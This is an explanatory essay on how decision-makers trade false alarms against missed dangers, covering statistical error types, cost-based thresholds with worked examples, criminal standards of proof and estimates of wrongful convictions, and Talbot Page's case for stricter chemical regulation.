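# False alarms and missed catastrophes: why courts and risk regulators guard against opposite errors

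## The two kinds of error and how one is traded for the other

Anyone who must decide from imperfect evidence whether something is dangerous can make two kinds of error. One is a false alarm, which means treating something safe as dangerous, as when a jury convicts an innocent defendant, an agency bans a harmless chemical, or a town evacuates for a storm that never arrives. The other is a miss, which means treating something dangerous as safe, as when a guilty defendant is acquitted or a poison stays on sale. If the harm is large enough, a miss is called a missed catastrophe.

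| | The thing is dangerous | The thing is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision-maker acts** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **The decision-maker does not act** | Miss | Correct all-clear |

With the same evidence, people who try harder to avoid one of these errors will make the other more often. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to prevent one wrongful conviction (William Blackstone's eighteenth-century figure was ten to one), while the environmental economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that regulators of toxic chemicals should lean the opposite way. The theory behind this trade-off comes from statistics and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and most of it requires only school algebra.

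### The trouble with "type I" and "type II"

Statisticians usually call the two errors type I and type II. The labels depend on the null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error.

Whether a false alarm or a miss counts as a type I error depends on the null hypothesis. Suppose a toxicologist tests a pesticide and takes "this pesticide is harmless" as her null hypothesis. A false alarm is then a type I error and a miss is a type II error. A colleague who thinks manufacturers should have to demonstrate safety starts from "this pesticide is harmful". For him, clearing a harmful pesticide, which is a miss, is a type I error, and a false alarm is a type II error.

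Published authors sometimes mix up the labels "type I" and "type II". *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, a 2004 article by the law professor David Adelman in the Environmental Law Reporter, quotes Page's claim that a false negative (believing a dangerous chemical benign) is far worse than a false positive. Adelman inserts the label "Type I error" after Page's "false negative", but in the next paragraph he himself describes type I errors as "the risk of overregulating", which is a false alarm. Either use could be correct, depending on the null hypothesis, but the two are inconsistent. The slip doesn't damage his argument, though a reader who relied on the labels to follow it would soon be lost. "False alarm" and "miss" describe each mistake by what the danger turned out to be, so they keep their meaning whichever null hypothesis an investigator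 picks.

### Neyman and Pearson's courtroom

The modern treatment of the two errors goes back to the mathematician Jerzy Neyman and the statistician Egon Pearson. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that any test based on probability could show whether a particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep an investigator from being wrong too often in the long run. Under such a rule, the investigator calculates a quantity from the data, rejects the hypothesis if the quantity exceeds a fixed value, and accepts it otherwise. She may reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and can also work out how often she will reject false ones.

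Neyman and Pearson thought that investigators could rarely eliminate both errors, and that the more important one to avoid would vary from case to case. They took an example from Laplace, who had studied how many votes a panel of judges should need to convict a prisoner. They observed that the answer depends on whether it is worse to convict the innocent or to acquit the guilty. That in turn depends on whether the penalty is death or a fine, on the danger that released criminals pose to the community, and on current ethical views about punishment. They thought mathematics could show how to control and minimise the risks of error, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them. Five years earlier, in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928), they had written that tests "give no final verdict" and that an investigator can very rarely put all her reasons for accepting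 or rejecting a hypothesis into numbers.

In practice, however, a researcher today typically fixes the chance of a type I error at 5 percent and accepts whatever chance of a type II error results from the size of the study. *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) traces the 5 percent significance level to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1925 called it a convenient place to draw the line. To save space, Fisher's textbooks printed only a few values from each statistical table, including the one for 5 percent. Other researchers, including Neyman and Pearson, used the tables they had. By 1950 Neyman himself was writing that type I errors are the more important ones to avoid.

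That would do little harm if researchers always followed statistical theory and chose the null hypothesis so that the type I error was the graver one. But as Adelman points out, they nearly always use "no effect" as the null hypothesis. In a study of a possible hazard, they therefore limit to 5 percent the chance of finding a risk that does not exist.

The statistical power of such a study is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, so the chance of missing a real effect of that size is one minus the power. Adelman reverses this definition too, describing power as the probability of accepting a false null hypothesis, even though he recommends that experiments have high power. A small study can keep its false-alarm rate at exactly 5 percent and still miss most of the real effects it was meant to detect, in which case finding no significant effect is weak evidence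 of safety. Adelman borrows David Parkhurst's comparison to someone who looks quickly around a messy garage, finds no pliers, and has learned little about whether they are there.

### Where the threshold belongs

Neyman and Pearson left the balance to the investigator's judgement, but once she has put a cost on each error, the rest is arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence she has, that the thing in front of her is dangerous. A false alarm costs *C*, a miss costs *L*, and correct decisions cost nothing. If she acts, she pays *C* whenever the thing turns out to be safe, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If she does nothing, she pays *L* whenever it turns out to be dangerous, and her expected cost is *p* × *L*. Acting is the cheaper course when

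(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *L*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is a special case of a more general rule. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states that rule for computer classifiers, which should choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, given a cost for every combination of decision and truth. The threshold depends only on the cost ratio *L*/*C*. If the two errors are equally bad, she should act when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she should act when the probability of danger exceeds one in ten, and if it is a thousand times as bad, when the probability exceeds one in 1,001.

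The derivation assumes that acting averts the whole loss. Often it averts only part of it, and then *L* must stand for the part averted. If the cost ratio is a thousand to one but the precaution prevents only a tenth of the harm, the effective ratio is a hundred to one, and the threshold rises from about 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. A precaution that prevents nothing is a waste at any probability, however large the possible loss.

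The assumption that correct decisions are free needs a smaller correction, because an evacuation costs money even when the hurricane comes. If acting costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, the threshold becomes *C*/*L*. When the harm costs a thousand times as much as the precaution, the threshold is one in 1,000 instead of one in 1,001, a negligible difference. The difference matters when the two costs are close. If they are equal, taking the precaution never leaves anyone better off, even when the danger is certain.

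### A worked example

An inspector tests many items, and the test gives each one a score. Safe items score 0 on average and dangerous ones 2. Scores in both groups follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap, and a safe item is as likely to score 1 as a dangerous one. The base rate, which is the share of all the items that are dangerous, is one in a hundred. A miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so *C* is 1 and *L* is 1,000.

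Suppose the inspector follows the 5 percent convention, with "this item is safe" as her null hypothesis. She sounds the alarm at any score above 1.645, because only 5 percent of safe items score that high. She misses the 36 percent of dangerous items that score lower, so the power of her test is 64 percent. Her expected loss per item is 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 for false alarms plus 0.01 × 0.36 × 1,000 for misses, or about 3.7.

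She can find the best cutoff using odds. Before the test, the odds that an item is dangerous are 1 to 99. A score of *x* multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a dangerous item produces that score than a safe one does. For these two curves, the ratio is e^(2*x* − 2). The threshold of one in 1,001 equals odds of 1 to 1,000, so she should act whenever e^(2*x* − 2) / 99 exceeds 1/1,000, which puts the cutoff at about −0.16. The general formula in Kaivanto and Kwon gives the same cutoff.

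| Rule | Safe items that set off the alarm | Dangerous items missed | Expected loss per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0% | 100% | 10 |
| Act above 1.645 | 5% | 36% | 3.7 |
| Act above −0.16 | 56% | 1.6% | 0.71 |
| Always act | 100% | 0% | 0.99 |

The best cutoff lies below the average score of a safe item. Before any test, an item has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, which is already ten times the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. The inspector should therefore act by default and use the test only to identify items with scores low enough to leave alone. The 5 percent convention leads to greater losses here than skipping the test and treating every item as dangerous. Its cutoff of 1.645 would be right if a miss were about 27 times as bad as a false alarm, so an inspector who adopts it out of habit is implicitly accepting that ratio.

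Out of 100,000 items, 1,000 are dangerous. With the best cutoff, the inspector catches about 984 of them but also raises some 55,600 false alarms, so about 98 of every 100 alarms are false. Compared with the 5 percent rule, the best cutoff raises roughly 147 extra false alarms for each extra danger caught. Missing a danger is as bad as raising 1,000 false alarms, so the extra alarms are easily justified.

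The stricter cutoff would not have spared her the embarrassment either. Only 5 percent of safe items score above 1.645, but safe items so outnumber dangerous ones that 89 percent of the alarms at that cutoff are also false. People, including judges, often confuse these two percentages. Adelman cites *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), in which a federal appeals court took a 95 percent confidence level to mean that a scientific fact is at least 95 percent certain. The significance level is the share of safe items that set off an alarm, while the share of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate of dangerous items.

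The base rate can also reverse this result. Suppose the test is the same and a miss is still a thousand times worse than a false alarm, but only one item in 100,000 is dangerous. The best cutoff then rises to about 3.3, which is stricter than any 5 percent rule. The inspector is right to use this cutoff, even though she misses nine dangers in ten, and she almost never raises a false alarm. So the greater harm of a miss does not by itself justify a low bar for alarms. Someone who argues from the size of a possible disaster also needs to estimate how likely it is.

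### The smoke detector principle

Biologists reached the same result by asking why bodies overreact. Vomiting, coughing and panic are defences that usually go off when nothing is seriously wrong. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), considers an animal that hears a noise which might be a predator. Running away burns 300 kilocalories, while failing to run from a real attack does harm equivalent, on average, to losing 300,000. If flight gives complete protection, natural selection should favour animals that run whenever the chance of a predator exceeds one in a thousand. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 flights will be unnecessary. On his website, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe his own calculations. He named the result the smoke detector principle, because people put up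 with alarms over burnt toast to avoid sleeping through a fire.

In *The smoke detector principle*, a shorter statement of the idea, Nesse (2018) uses a hundred-to-one ratio and concludes that 99 percent of responses will be false alarms. Strictly, that holds only for cues exactly at the threshold. Animals also run from louder noises, which are more likely to come from lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. In the inspector's case, the share is 1,000 in 1,001 at the cutoff and about 98 in 100 overall. The gap between the two figures depends on how many strong signals come in.

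Critics often complain that most of an agency's warnings were false. Under this principle, that doesn't show the agency set its threshold badly, because a well-set threshold for a rare and severe danger produces mostly false warnings. But a smoke detector that goes off at random also gives mostly false alarms. To tell a good detector from a random one, we need to know how many fires each caught and how burdensome its alarms were.

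A more serious problem is that the formula treats each decision as if it were the only one. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that loses one unit of energy reserves at every step and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is near or if its reserves run out, and it can reproduce only once they reach ten units. The warning signals followed the same two bell curves as the inspector's test, with averages of 0 and 2. As the chance of danger rose from 5 to 20 percent, the animal did better to require a stronger signal before fleeing, whereas under the standard theory it should require a weaker one.

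This is because an animal that flees still needs to eat, so it has to come back later, hungrier, and face the same odds. When Trimmer and colleagues considered an animal that could flee without running down its reserves, they got the standard result again. A decision-maker who faces a long series of warnings may be in the hungry animal's position if each alarm uses up money or goodwill that she will want for the next one. She then can't assign a fixed value in advance to the harm of a false alarm.

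### Better evidence

So far the inspector has only moved a cutoff along a fixed pair of curves, and each move reduces misses but adds false alarms, or the reverse. She can reduce both only by getting better evidence, which moves the two curves further apart.

Suppose she takes four independent readings of each item and averages them. The averages scatter half as widely as single readings, so the two groups overlap much less. If the base rate and the losses from each kind of error stay the same, the best cutoff on the average score is about 0.71. False alarms fall from 56 to 8 percent of safe items, misses fall from 1.6 to 0.5 percent of dangerous ones, and the expected loss falls from 0.71 to 0.13. Nesse makes the same point about bodies, that more information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety. Good evidence also makes the choice of threshold matter less. With one reading,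 the 5 percent convention had five times the expected loss of the best rule, but with four it does tolerably well, with an expected loss of 0.14.

Gathering more evidence is also a burden. The three extra readings save the inspector a little under 0.6 of a false alarm per item, and if taking them is a greater burden than that, she should do without them. In medicine, tests carry risks for the patient. Pauker and Kassirer took these into account in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where a doctor can withhold treatment, test further, or treat at once. Their method sets two thresholds for the probability of disease instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without further tests above the upper one, because a test is worth its risks only between them. The calculation assumes that there is time to test. When a danger may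 arrive before the results do, waiting for better evidence adds to the risk of a miss.

At the other extreme, evidence can be so poor that it should not affect the decision. If the gap between the inspector's two averages shrinks from 2 to 0.2, with the base rate and costs at their original values, her best cutoff drops to about 11.5 standard deviations below the average safe item. No item will ever score that low, so in practice she acts every time and can ignore the scores. Kaivanto and Kwon base their account of the precautionary principle on this case. The principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before science has established the harm. Under its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. On Kaivanto and Kwon's reading,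 officials who follow the principle do what a full calculation would have told them to do when evidence is weak and a miss is very harmful. They present this as an exact solution. With normal curves it is only an approximation, because the best cutoff is always finite, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

### "Minimise misses" has a trivial answer

An inspector who wanted only to avoid misses could sound the alarm at every item without testing any, and a court that wanted only to avoid convicting the innocent could acquit every defendant. In the original example, constant alarm is a passable policy, with a loss of 0.99 compared with 0.71 for the best rule. If only one item in 100,000 is dangerous, the loss from constant alarm is about a hundred times that of either the best rule or never acting.

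Page says that regulators should worry more about misses, and Blackstone says that courts should worry more about wrongful convictions. Read charitably, each is proposing where to set the threshold. An opponent can argue that the harm is smaller than claimed, that the precaution is more expensive or would not work, or that the danger is much rarer than those who warn of it suppose.

Some versions of the precautionary principle do not allow such replies. Kaivanto and Kwon quote one that would forbid a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur", and point out that, read literally, this demands certainty. No test with overlapping curves can provide certainty, so an inspector bound by that rule would never clear an item, however low it scored and however many readings she took.

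## The criminal trial: accepting false acquittals to avoid false convictions

William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* in the 1760s that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer." The sentence comes from a passage that asks courts to be cautious with circumstantial evidence, rather than to be certain. He supports it with two rules from the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale. Courts should not convict a man of theft merely because he can't explain how he came by the goods, and they should not convict anyone of murder until somebody has found the body. Hale knew of two cases in which someone was hanged for murder while the supposed victim was still alive.

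Blackstone did not calculate the number ten. Hale wrote five, the fifteenth-century judge John Fortescue twenty, Benjamin Franklin a hundred and the medieval Jewish jurist Maimonides a thousand. In *n Guilty Men*, a survey of the maxim, the legal scholar Alexander Volokh also found writers who gave only "a few", "several" or "a goodly number".

### Two readings of ten to one

On one reading, the maxim means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A jury following the threshold formula should then convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. The criminal standard of proof is "beyond a reasonable doubt", and lawyers who put a number on it usually say 90 percent. As the philosopher Larry Laudan points out in *‘Not Guilty’* (2016), few legal systems define the standard that precisely.

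Many writers, including the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in *Legal risk, legal evidence and the arithmetic of criminal justice* (2018), instead read the maxim as a ratio of errors made, with ten guilty people acquitted for every innocent person convicted. But that ratio depends on what share of defendants are guilty. Suppose a court tries 1,000 people and reaches the right verdict for 95 percent of the guilty and 95 percent of the innocent.

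| Guilty defendants | False acquittals | False convictions | Ratio | Share of convictions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 45 | 5 | 9 to 1 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 25 | 25 | 1 to 1 | 5% |

The court is equally accurate in both rows, and the ratio differs only because prosecutors charged more innocent people in the second. Reducing errors can even move the ratio further from Blackstone's ten to one. If better detective work cut the false acquittals in the first row from 45 to 20 and the five false convictions remained, the ratio would drop to four to one. A standard of proof can reflect how much worse a false conviction is considered than a false acquittal, but it can't guarantee how many of each will occur for every one of the other.

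It is also doubtful that jurors apply a threshold near 91 percent. The legal theorist Diego Dei Vecchi cites an English survey from around 1970 in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*. In that survey, 54 percent of jurors said they would need to be at least 90 percent sure to convict, while 26 percent would convict if they were less than 70 percent sure. Findley (2018) doubts in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System* that jurors calculate at all. He prefers the view that the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" makes a juror who already thinks the defendant "did it" stop and ask whether he is as sure as the law requires.

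A high probability may not be enough, either. In a standard puzzle about evidence, 1,000 people are watching a match, but only ten bought tickets and the rest climbed the fence. A spectator picked at random is 99 percent likely to have climbed the fence, yet few people think a court should convict him on that figure alone. Pritchard's account of risk offers an explanation. He compares two bombs, each with odds of 14 million to one against exploding. One will explode if certain lottery numbers are drawn, and the other only if three absurd coincidences occur. He thinks the lottery bomb is riskier because only a few balls have to fall differently for it to explode. Likewise, the accused spectator could easily have been one of the ten who paid. Someone who cares only about expected harm will answer that the bombs are equally risky because their odds are the same, and I see no way to refute her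 by appealing to intuitions about bombs. Still, people's reluctance to convict the spectator suggests that courts want evidence about the particular defendant as well as a high probability of guilt.

### Why courts lean towards acquittal

The most common reason for preferring false acquittals to false convictions is the severity of punishment. A wrongful conviction can take decades of someone's life, or all of it, and where a crime did occur, it also leaves the real offender free. Another reason is that the defendant is weaker than the state, which has police, laboratories and full-time prosecutors. Laudan replies that American prosecutors often drop cases because they lack staff and money. But an office without enough staff and money for its whole caseload may still have far more than any one defendant.

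John Adams argued for protecting the innocent on grounds of the state's legitimacy when he defended British soldiers after the Boston Massacre of 1770. Crimes are so frequent, he said, that courts can't punish them all anyway. But if courts condemn the innocent, people will conclude that behaving well makes no difference and will lose their reason to support the law.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson contrasted punishing an innocent person, which is a wrong the state itself commits, with acquitting a guilty one, which is an omission. The state fails to impose a deserved punishment, but the person acquitted is responsible for any later crime he commits. How much this matters depends on whether we think a government is less responsible for harm it fails to prevent than for harm it inflicts. Many people accept that about individuals but doubt it about governments, which exist partly to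 protect citizens from one another.

American law forbids a second trial after an acquittal, however strong the new evidence, but a convicted person can appeal. This complicates the case for preferring false acquittals to false convictions, because courts can in principle correct the error they try hardest to avoid. In practice they rarely do, and they cannot reverse an execution.

Civil courts have less reason to favor one side. If a court wrongly orders one company to pay another $10,000, the defendant loses the same amount the claimant would lose if the court wrongly rejected the claim. When the two errors are equally costly, the claimant should win if the probability that the claim is true exceeds one half. This is roughly the usual civil standard, the "preponderance of the evidence". The claimant still bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is exactly balanced.

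### How often courts convict the innocent

Nobody can simply count false convictions, because courts do not recognise them when they make them. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court once put the American error rate at 0.027 percent. That figure came from dividing the known exonerations, nearly all in murder and rape cases, by all felony convictions, including those for crimes such as car theft and tax evasion, which hardly anyone re-examines.

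Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, studied death sentences, the cases in which lawyers and judges look hardest for mistakes. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 through 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6 percent, were exonerated in proceedings that began by the end of 2004. This figure understates the errors because many prisoners had reached death row only recently and many others had their sentences reduced to life, after which the search for errors largely stops. Gross and colleagues found that exonerations were about one-eighth as frequent among prisoners who no longer faced execution as among those who still did.

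To correct for this, they used survival analysis, a method from medicine for estimating deaths from a disease when some patients leave the study early. They treated exoneration like death and a prisoner leaving death row like a patient leaving the study. They estimated that if everyone had remained under threat of execution, 4.1 percent would have been exonerated within 21.4 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 percent.

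The calculation assumes that prisoners who leave death row are as likely to merit exoneration as those who stay. Gross and colleagues think that executed prisoners are probably less likely to be innocent, and that prisoners who receive a reduced sentence are more likely to be, because doubts about guilt often prompt the reduction. When they assumed no exonerations among the executed and twice the average rate among the resentenced, the estimate rose to 4.4 percent. If a tenth of the exonerated were actually guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7 percent.

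The researchers call the 4.1 percent estimate conservative, since it also assumes that every innocent prisoner who stays on death row long enough is exonerated. They don't apply it to other crimes, because police and prosecutors may pursue weaker cases after a killing. The estimate is also a different measure from the chance that a jury convicts an innocent defendant, which was 5 percent in both rows of the table.

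### How often the guilty go free

False acquittals are even harder to count, since almost nobody investigates them afterwards. Laudan's *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent* tries to estimate their number indirectly, starting with 232,000 people arrested for violent crimes in the United States in 2008 but not convicted. Only 15,000 of them went to trial. Prosecutors or judges dropped the charges against the rest.

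Laudan uses two sources to estimate how many guilty defendants are acquitted at trial. The first is Scottish verdicts from the mid-2000s, when juries could acquit with either "not proven" or "not guilty". In homicide cases, 71 percent of acquittals were "not proven", which Laudan takes to mean that the jurors thought the defendant was probably guilty. The second is a 1960s study of American juries, in which judges considered only 5 percent of trials clear cases for acquittal. Since about a third of trials for violent crime end in acquittal, he infers that some 85 percent of acquittals were close calls. He settles on 75 percent as the share of acquitted defendants who are guilty, which gives about 11,200 people.

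He estimates from prosecutors' stated reasons that 56 percent of the dropped cases ended for causes unrelated to the evidence. He assumes that two-thirds of those defendants were guilty, because juries convict about two-thirds of the people they try, which gives 81,000 guilty defendants. His total is 93,000 guilty defendants, or 40 percent of everyone who went free, although he later gives the total as 88,000. He compares this with 11,000 false convictions, which are 3 percent of all convictions for violent crime.

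Dei Vecchi finds several faults in Laudan's estimate of false acquittals at trial. Scottish jurors may have used "not proven" for any case short of proof, including cases where they thought guilt unlikely. Laudan also applies Scottish verdicts and the opinions of judges from the 1960s to American trials in 2008 without showing that they are comparable. Finally, Laudan treats "probably guilty" as "guilty". If jurors are 70 percent sure that each defendant in a group is guilty, and their confidence is well founded, 30 percent of the group are innocent, yet Laudan counts the whole group as false acquittals.

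Even if Laudan's total of 93,000 false acquittals were right, it would be weak evidence against the reasonable-doubt standard. By his own account, prosecutors or judges dropped 81,000 of those cases for reasons other than the evidence, such as an expired time limit or a shortage of staff, and a lower standard of proof would prevent few of them. Findley adds that there is no independent way to verify false acquittals, whereas new evidence sometimes proves a convicted person innocent. He also notes that some juries acquit people they believe guilty because they think the law or the prosecution is unjust.

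### The victims of people wrongly acquitted

In a story that lawyers tell, a British lawyer explains to a Chinese law professor that it is better for ninety-nine guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be executed. The professor asks, "Better for whom?" Laudan and the law professor Ronald Allen take up that question in *Deadly Dilemmas II* (2010), where they argue that anyone designing rules for trials or bail must consider how those rules affect behaviour outside the courtroom. Laudan had already proposed, in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008), comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with her risk of becoming the victim of someone falsely acquitted.

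Findley summarises the figures that Laudan later added to this argument. A violent offender who goes free commits 1.2 further violent crimes on average, so a false acquittal causes 1.2 harms. A false conviction causes 2.2, one to the prisoner and 1.2 through the real offender, still at large. A false conviction is therefore a little under twice as harmful as a false acquittal, and the threshold formula puts the standard of proof at about 65 percent. Laudan favours "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the civil and criminal ones. In Laudan (2018), he concentrates on repeat offenders and would apply this standard to them.

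The result depends heavily on treating a wrongful conviction as one harm, equal to one violent crime. If years in prison are as bad as ten such crimes, the ratio becomes 11.2 to 1.2 and the threshold returns to about 90 percent. Laudan replies, according to Rutgers' review of his 2016 book *The Law's Flaws*, that many prisoners don't serve their full sentences, while 38 percent of armed robberies and 30 percent of aggravated assaults cause serious injury. That narrows the gap between the harm of prison and the harm of violent crime when sentences are short, but only slightly when someone serves twenty years.

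The same review gives Laudan's estimate that false acquittals do 4.7 times as much total harm as false convictions. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show that the standard is too high. The inspector in the previous section still lost more than three times as much from false alarms as from misses when she used her best cutoff. Whether the standard is too high depends on how many errors of each kind a change would add or remove. Prosecutors now drop many cases they expect to lose, so a lower standard would bring weaker cases to trial, and probably more innocent defendants.

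Findley also objects that Laudan's proposal would send more people to prison in a country that already imprisons too many, and that poor and minority defendants would suffer most. He would rather improve the evidence, which can reduce both kinds of error at once. That is better where possible, but a jury still needs a standard for whatever doubt remains. Laudan's underlying complaint therefore holds despite the problems with his figures. Malarino (2024) renews it in *The standard of proof and crime prevention*, arguing that the traditional view neglects the crimes that convicting more guilty people would prevent.

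### Whether both errors weaken deterrence equally

Economists have a different objection to the tilt. Suppose a theft brings a gain *g*, and the punishment is equivalent to a fine *f*. A thief escapes punishment with probability *q*, and an honest person suffers it by mistake with probability *r*. The thief expects to end up with *g* − (1 − *q*) × *f*, and the honest person with −*r* × *f*. Honesty pays better when

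*f* × (1 − *q* − *r*) > *g*.

Under this condition, adding a percentage point to either error rate weakens deterrence equally, because false acquittals make crime more attractive and false convictions make honesty less attractive. The economist Ivan Png showed this in 1986, and the part about false convictions is Adams's point about the innocent. If deterrence were the only aim, courts would have no reason to treat one error as ten times worse than the other.

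Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the claim on students in Milan. Each student had 10 euros and could steal another 10 from a stranger, at the risk of a 10-euro fine. In the first experiment, with 48 students, 29 percent stole when the system made no mistakes, 81 percent when half the thieves escaped the fine, and 87 percent when half the honest players were fined. In the second experiment, 144 students made a single choice each, and the gap between the two kinds of error was wider: 75 percent stole when thieves could escape, and 92 percent when honest players could be fined.

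False convictions did more damage, but Rizzolli and Stanca traced the difference to how people value money. An honest player who pays the fine loses his last 10 euros, while a thief who escapes it keeps a second 10, which most people value less than the first. When they changed the starting sums to remove this difference, the gap disappeared. The experiments therefore give some support for treating false convictions as worse than false acquittals, but not for a ratio close to ten to one. Their error rates of 50 percent also make them very different from any real court.

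In *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) studied a game where players contributed to a common fund and risked fines for holding money back. Contributions fell equally whether the error was fining players who had contributed or failing to fine those who hadn't. Players would pay more to prevent wrongful fines than missed ones, but the difference was only what their own expected earnings justified.

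Png's result also depends on the kind of mistake. Rizzolli and Stanca cite the economist Henrik Lando's argument that convicting the wrong person for a crime that did occur doesn't weaken deterrence. People run that risk whether or not they commit crimes themselves, so it gives them no extra reason to commit one. On this view, the case for avoiding such convictions has to rest on the injustice to the prisoner.

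Punishment also burdens prisoners and taxpayers. *Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error* (Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana, 2020) includes this burden in a theoretical model and finds that the best policy convicts less often than the one that deters the most crime. In the model, the median voter would choose a policy between the two.

Voters' stated preferences depend partly on the question. Mungan and colleagues use a 2006 survey of 35 countries and report that people in technologically advanced countries are more likely to say false convictions are the worse error. But they count only respondents who thought one error was worse than the other. In American polls that let people call the two errors equally bad, a majority did. Saying that false convictions are worse also doesn't show whether a respondent considers them twice as bad or a hundred times as bad.

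### What the tilt depends on

A ratio of ten to one makes sense only if a guilty person who goes free can do limited harm. Even Laudan, who thinks courts acquit too readily, puts that harm at 1.2 violent crimes. The more harm a false acquittal can cause, the lower the standard of proof should be. The German politician Wolfgang Schäuble similarly said that Blackstone's principle does not apply to preventing terrorist attacks, where one missed attack can kill hundreds of people.

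Which error an institution guards against more also depends on who suffers from a false alarm. In a criminal trial, the state locks up one person for something he did not do. A mistaken ban or evacuation can be very expensive, and can even kill people, but it doesn't label anyone a criminal. Timing also matters, because the crime is over by the time a trial begins, and acquitting for lack of evidence doesn't allow it to happen. But an official who waits for proof that a danger is real may get it only after the harm has been done.

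## Toxic chemicals: the argument for reversing the criminal standard

In a 1978 article, *A Generic View of Toxic Chemicals and Similar Risks*, Talbot Page argued for judging chemicals more harshly than defendants. He thought environmental risks tend to combine modest benefits with catastrophic harm. A regulator who bans a harmless chemical of this kind deprives society of only the modest benefits, but according to the passage Adelman quotes, the harm from clearing a dangerous one far outweighs its benefits.

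*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, summarises the rule Page drew from this. A regulator needs four quantities: the loss from a miss, the loss from a false alarm, and the probability of each. She should then choose the course with the lower expected loss, which Page thought clearly better than trying to avoid only one of the errors. Since the probabilities are hard to find, he offered a rule of thumb. Where the possible harm is many times the benefit, she should treat a chemical as hazardous if there is "at least a reasonable doubt" about its safety, without waiting until harm is more likely than not. This rule of thumb suits products that people can easily give up or replace, such as food colourings and fluorocarbon propellants.

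Page's phrase reverses the criminal standard. A jury acquits if it has a reasonable doubt about guilt, whereas Page would have a regulator step in if there is a reasonable doubt about safety. The same formula can produce both rules, depending on how bad each error is relative to the other. Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio implies that a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above about 91 percent. If missing a danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a regulator should act if the probability of danger is above about 9 percent.

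### The nausea drug

*On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation* (Page, 1983) illustrates the rule with a numerical example. A woman takes an anti-nausea drug during pregnancy, and her child is born without arms. She sues the manufacturer for $1 million. Both sides accept that figure but disagree about whether the drug caused the harm. A mistaken verdict would cost either side $1 million, so on the usual view of civil cases, which the legal scholar Richard Posner shared, the two errors are about equally bad.

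Page objected that a verdict also guides other manufacturers whose drugs have similar evidence against them. He supposed that a harmful drug of this kind would injure 1,000 children at $1 million each, a total of $1 billion. He also supposed that 10 million women took it and that each got relief worth $30 more than the drug cost to make and sell, a total net benefit of $300 million.

If manufacturers withdraw a safe drug, the women lose $300 million worth of relief. If manufacturers keep selling a harmful one, the children suffer $1 billion of harm but the women still get their relief, so the net loss is $700 million. A false alarm therefore costs $300 million and a miss costs $700 million, which puts the threshold at 30 percent. Page gets the same answer by dividing the benefit by the harm. The errors are equally costly, and a threshold of one half is right, only if the harm is exactly twice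 the benefit. If the benefit is greater than the harm, the court should not find the manufacturer liable even when everyone agrees that the drug causes birth defects.

A 30 percent chance of harm is well above a reasonable doubt. The threshold would fall to 9 percent only if the relief were worth about $9 to each woman instead of $30. So even a billion dollars in injuries to children justifies the reasonable-doubt rule only if the benefit is small enough.

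Page then imagined 1,000 cases with the same 30 percent threshold. The court puts the probability of harm at 10 percent in 300 of them, where the evidence is weak, at 40 percent in another 500, and at 80 percent in the last 200. Under Page's rule, the manufacturer loses the 700 cases above the threshold, and the court should expect 340 false alarms and 30 misses. If every case has the same costs as the nausea drug case, other rules compare as follows.

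| The court finds against the manufacturer | Safe drugs withdrawn | Harmful drugs left on sale | Cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 390 | $273 billion |
| Above 50 percent | 40 | 230 | $173 billion |
| Above 30 percent (Page's rule) | 340 | 30 | $123 billion |
| Always | 610 | 0 | $183 billion |

Page's court has the lowest losses even though it makes eleven false alarms for every miss. But if it eliminated the last 30 misses, it would add 270 false alarms, and its losses would be higher than those of a court using the ordinary civil standard.

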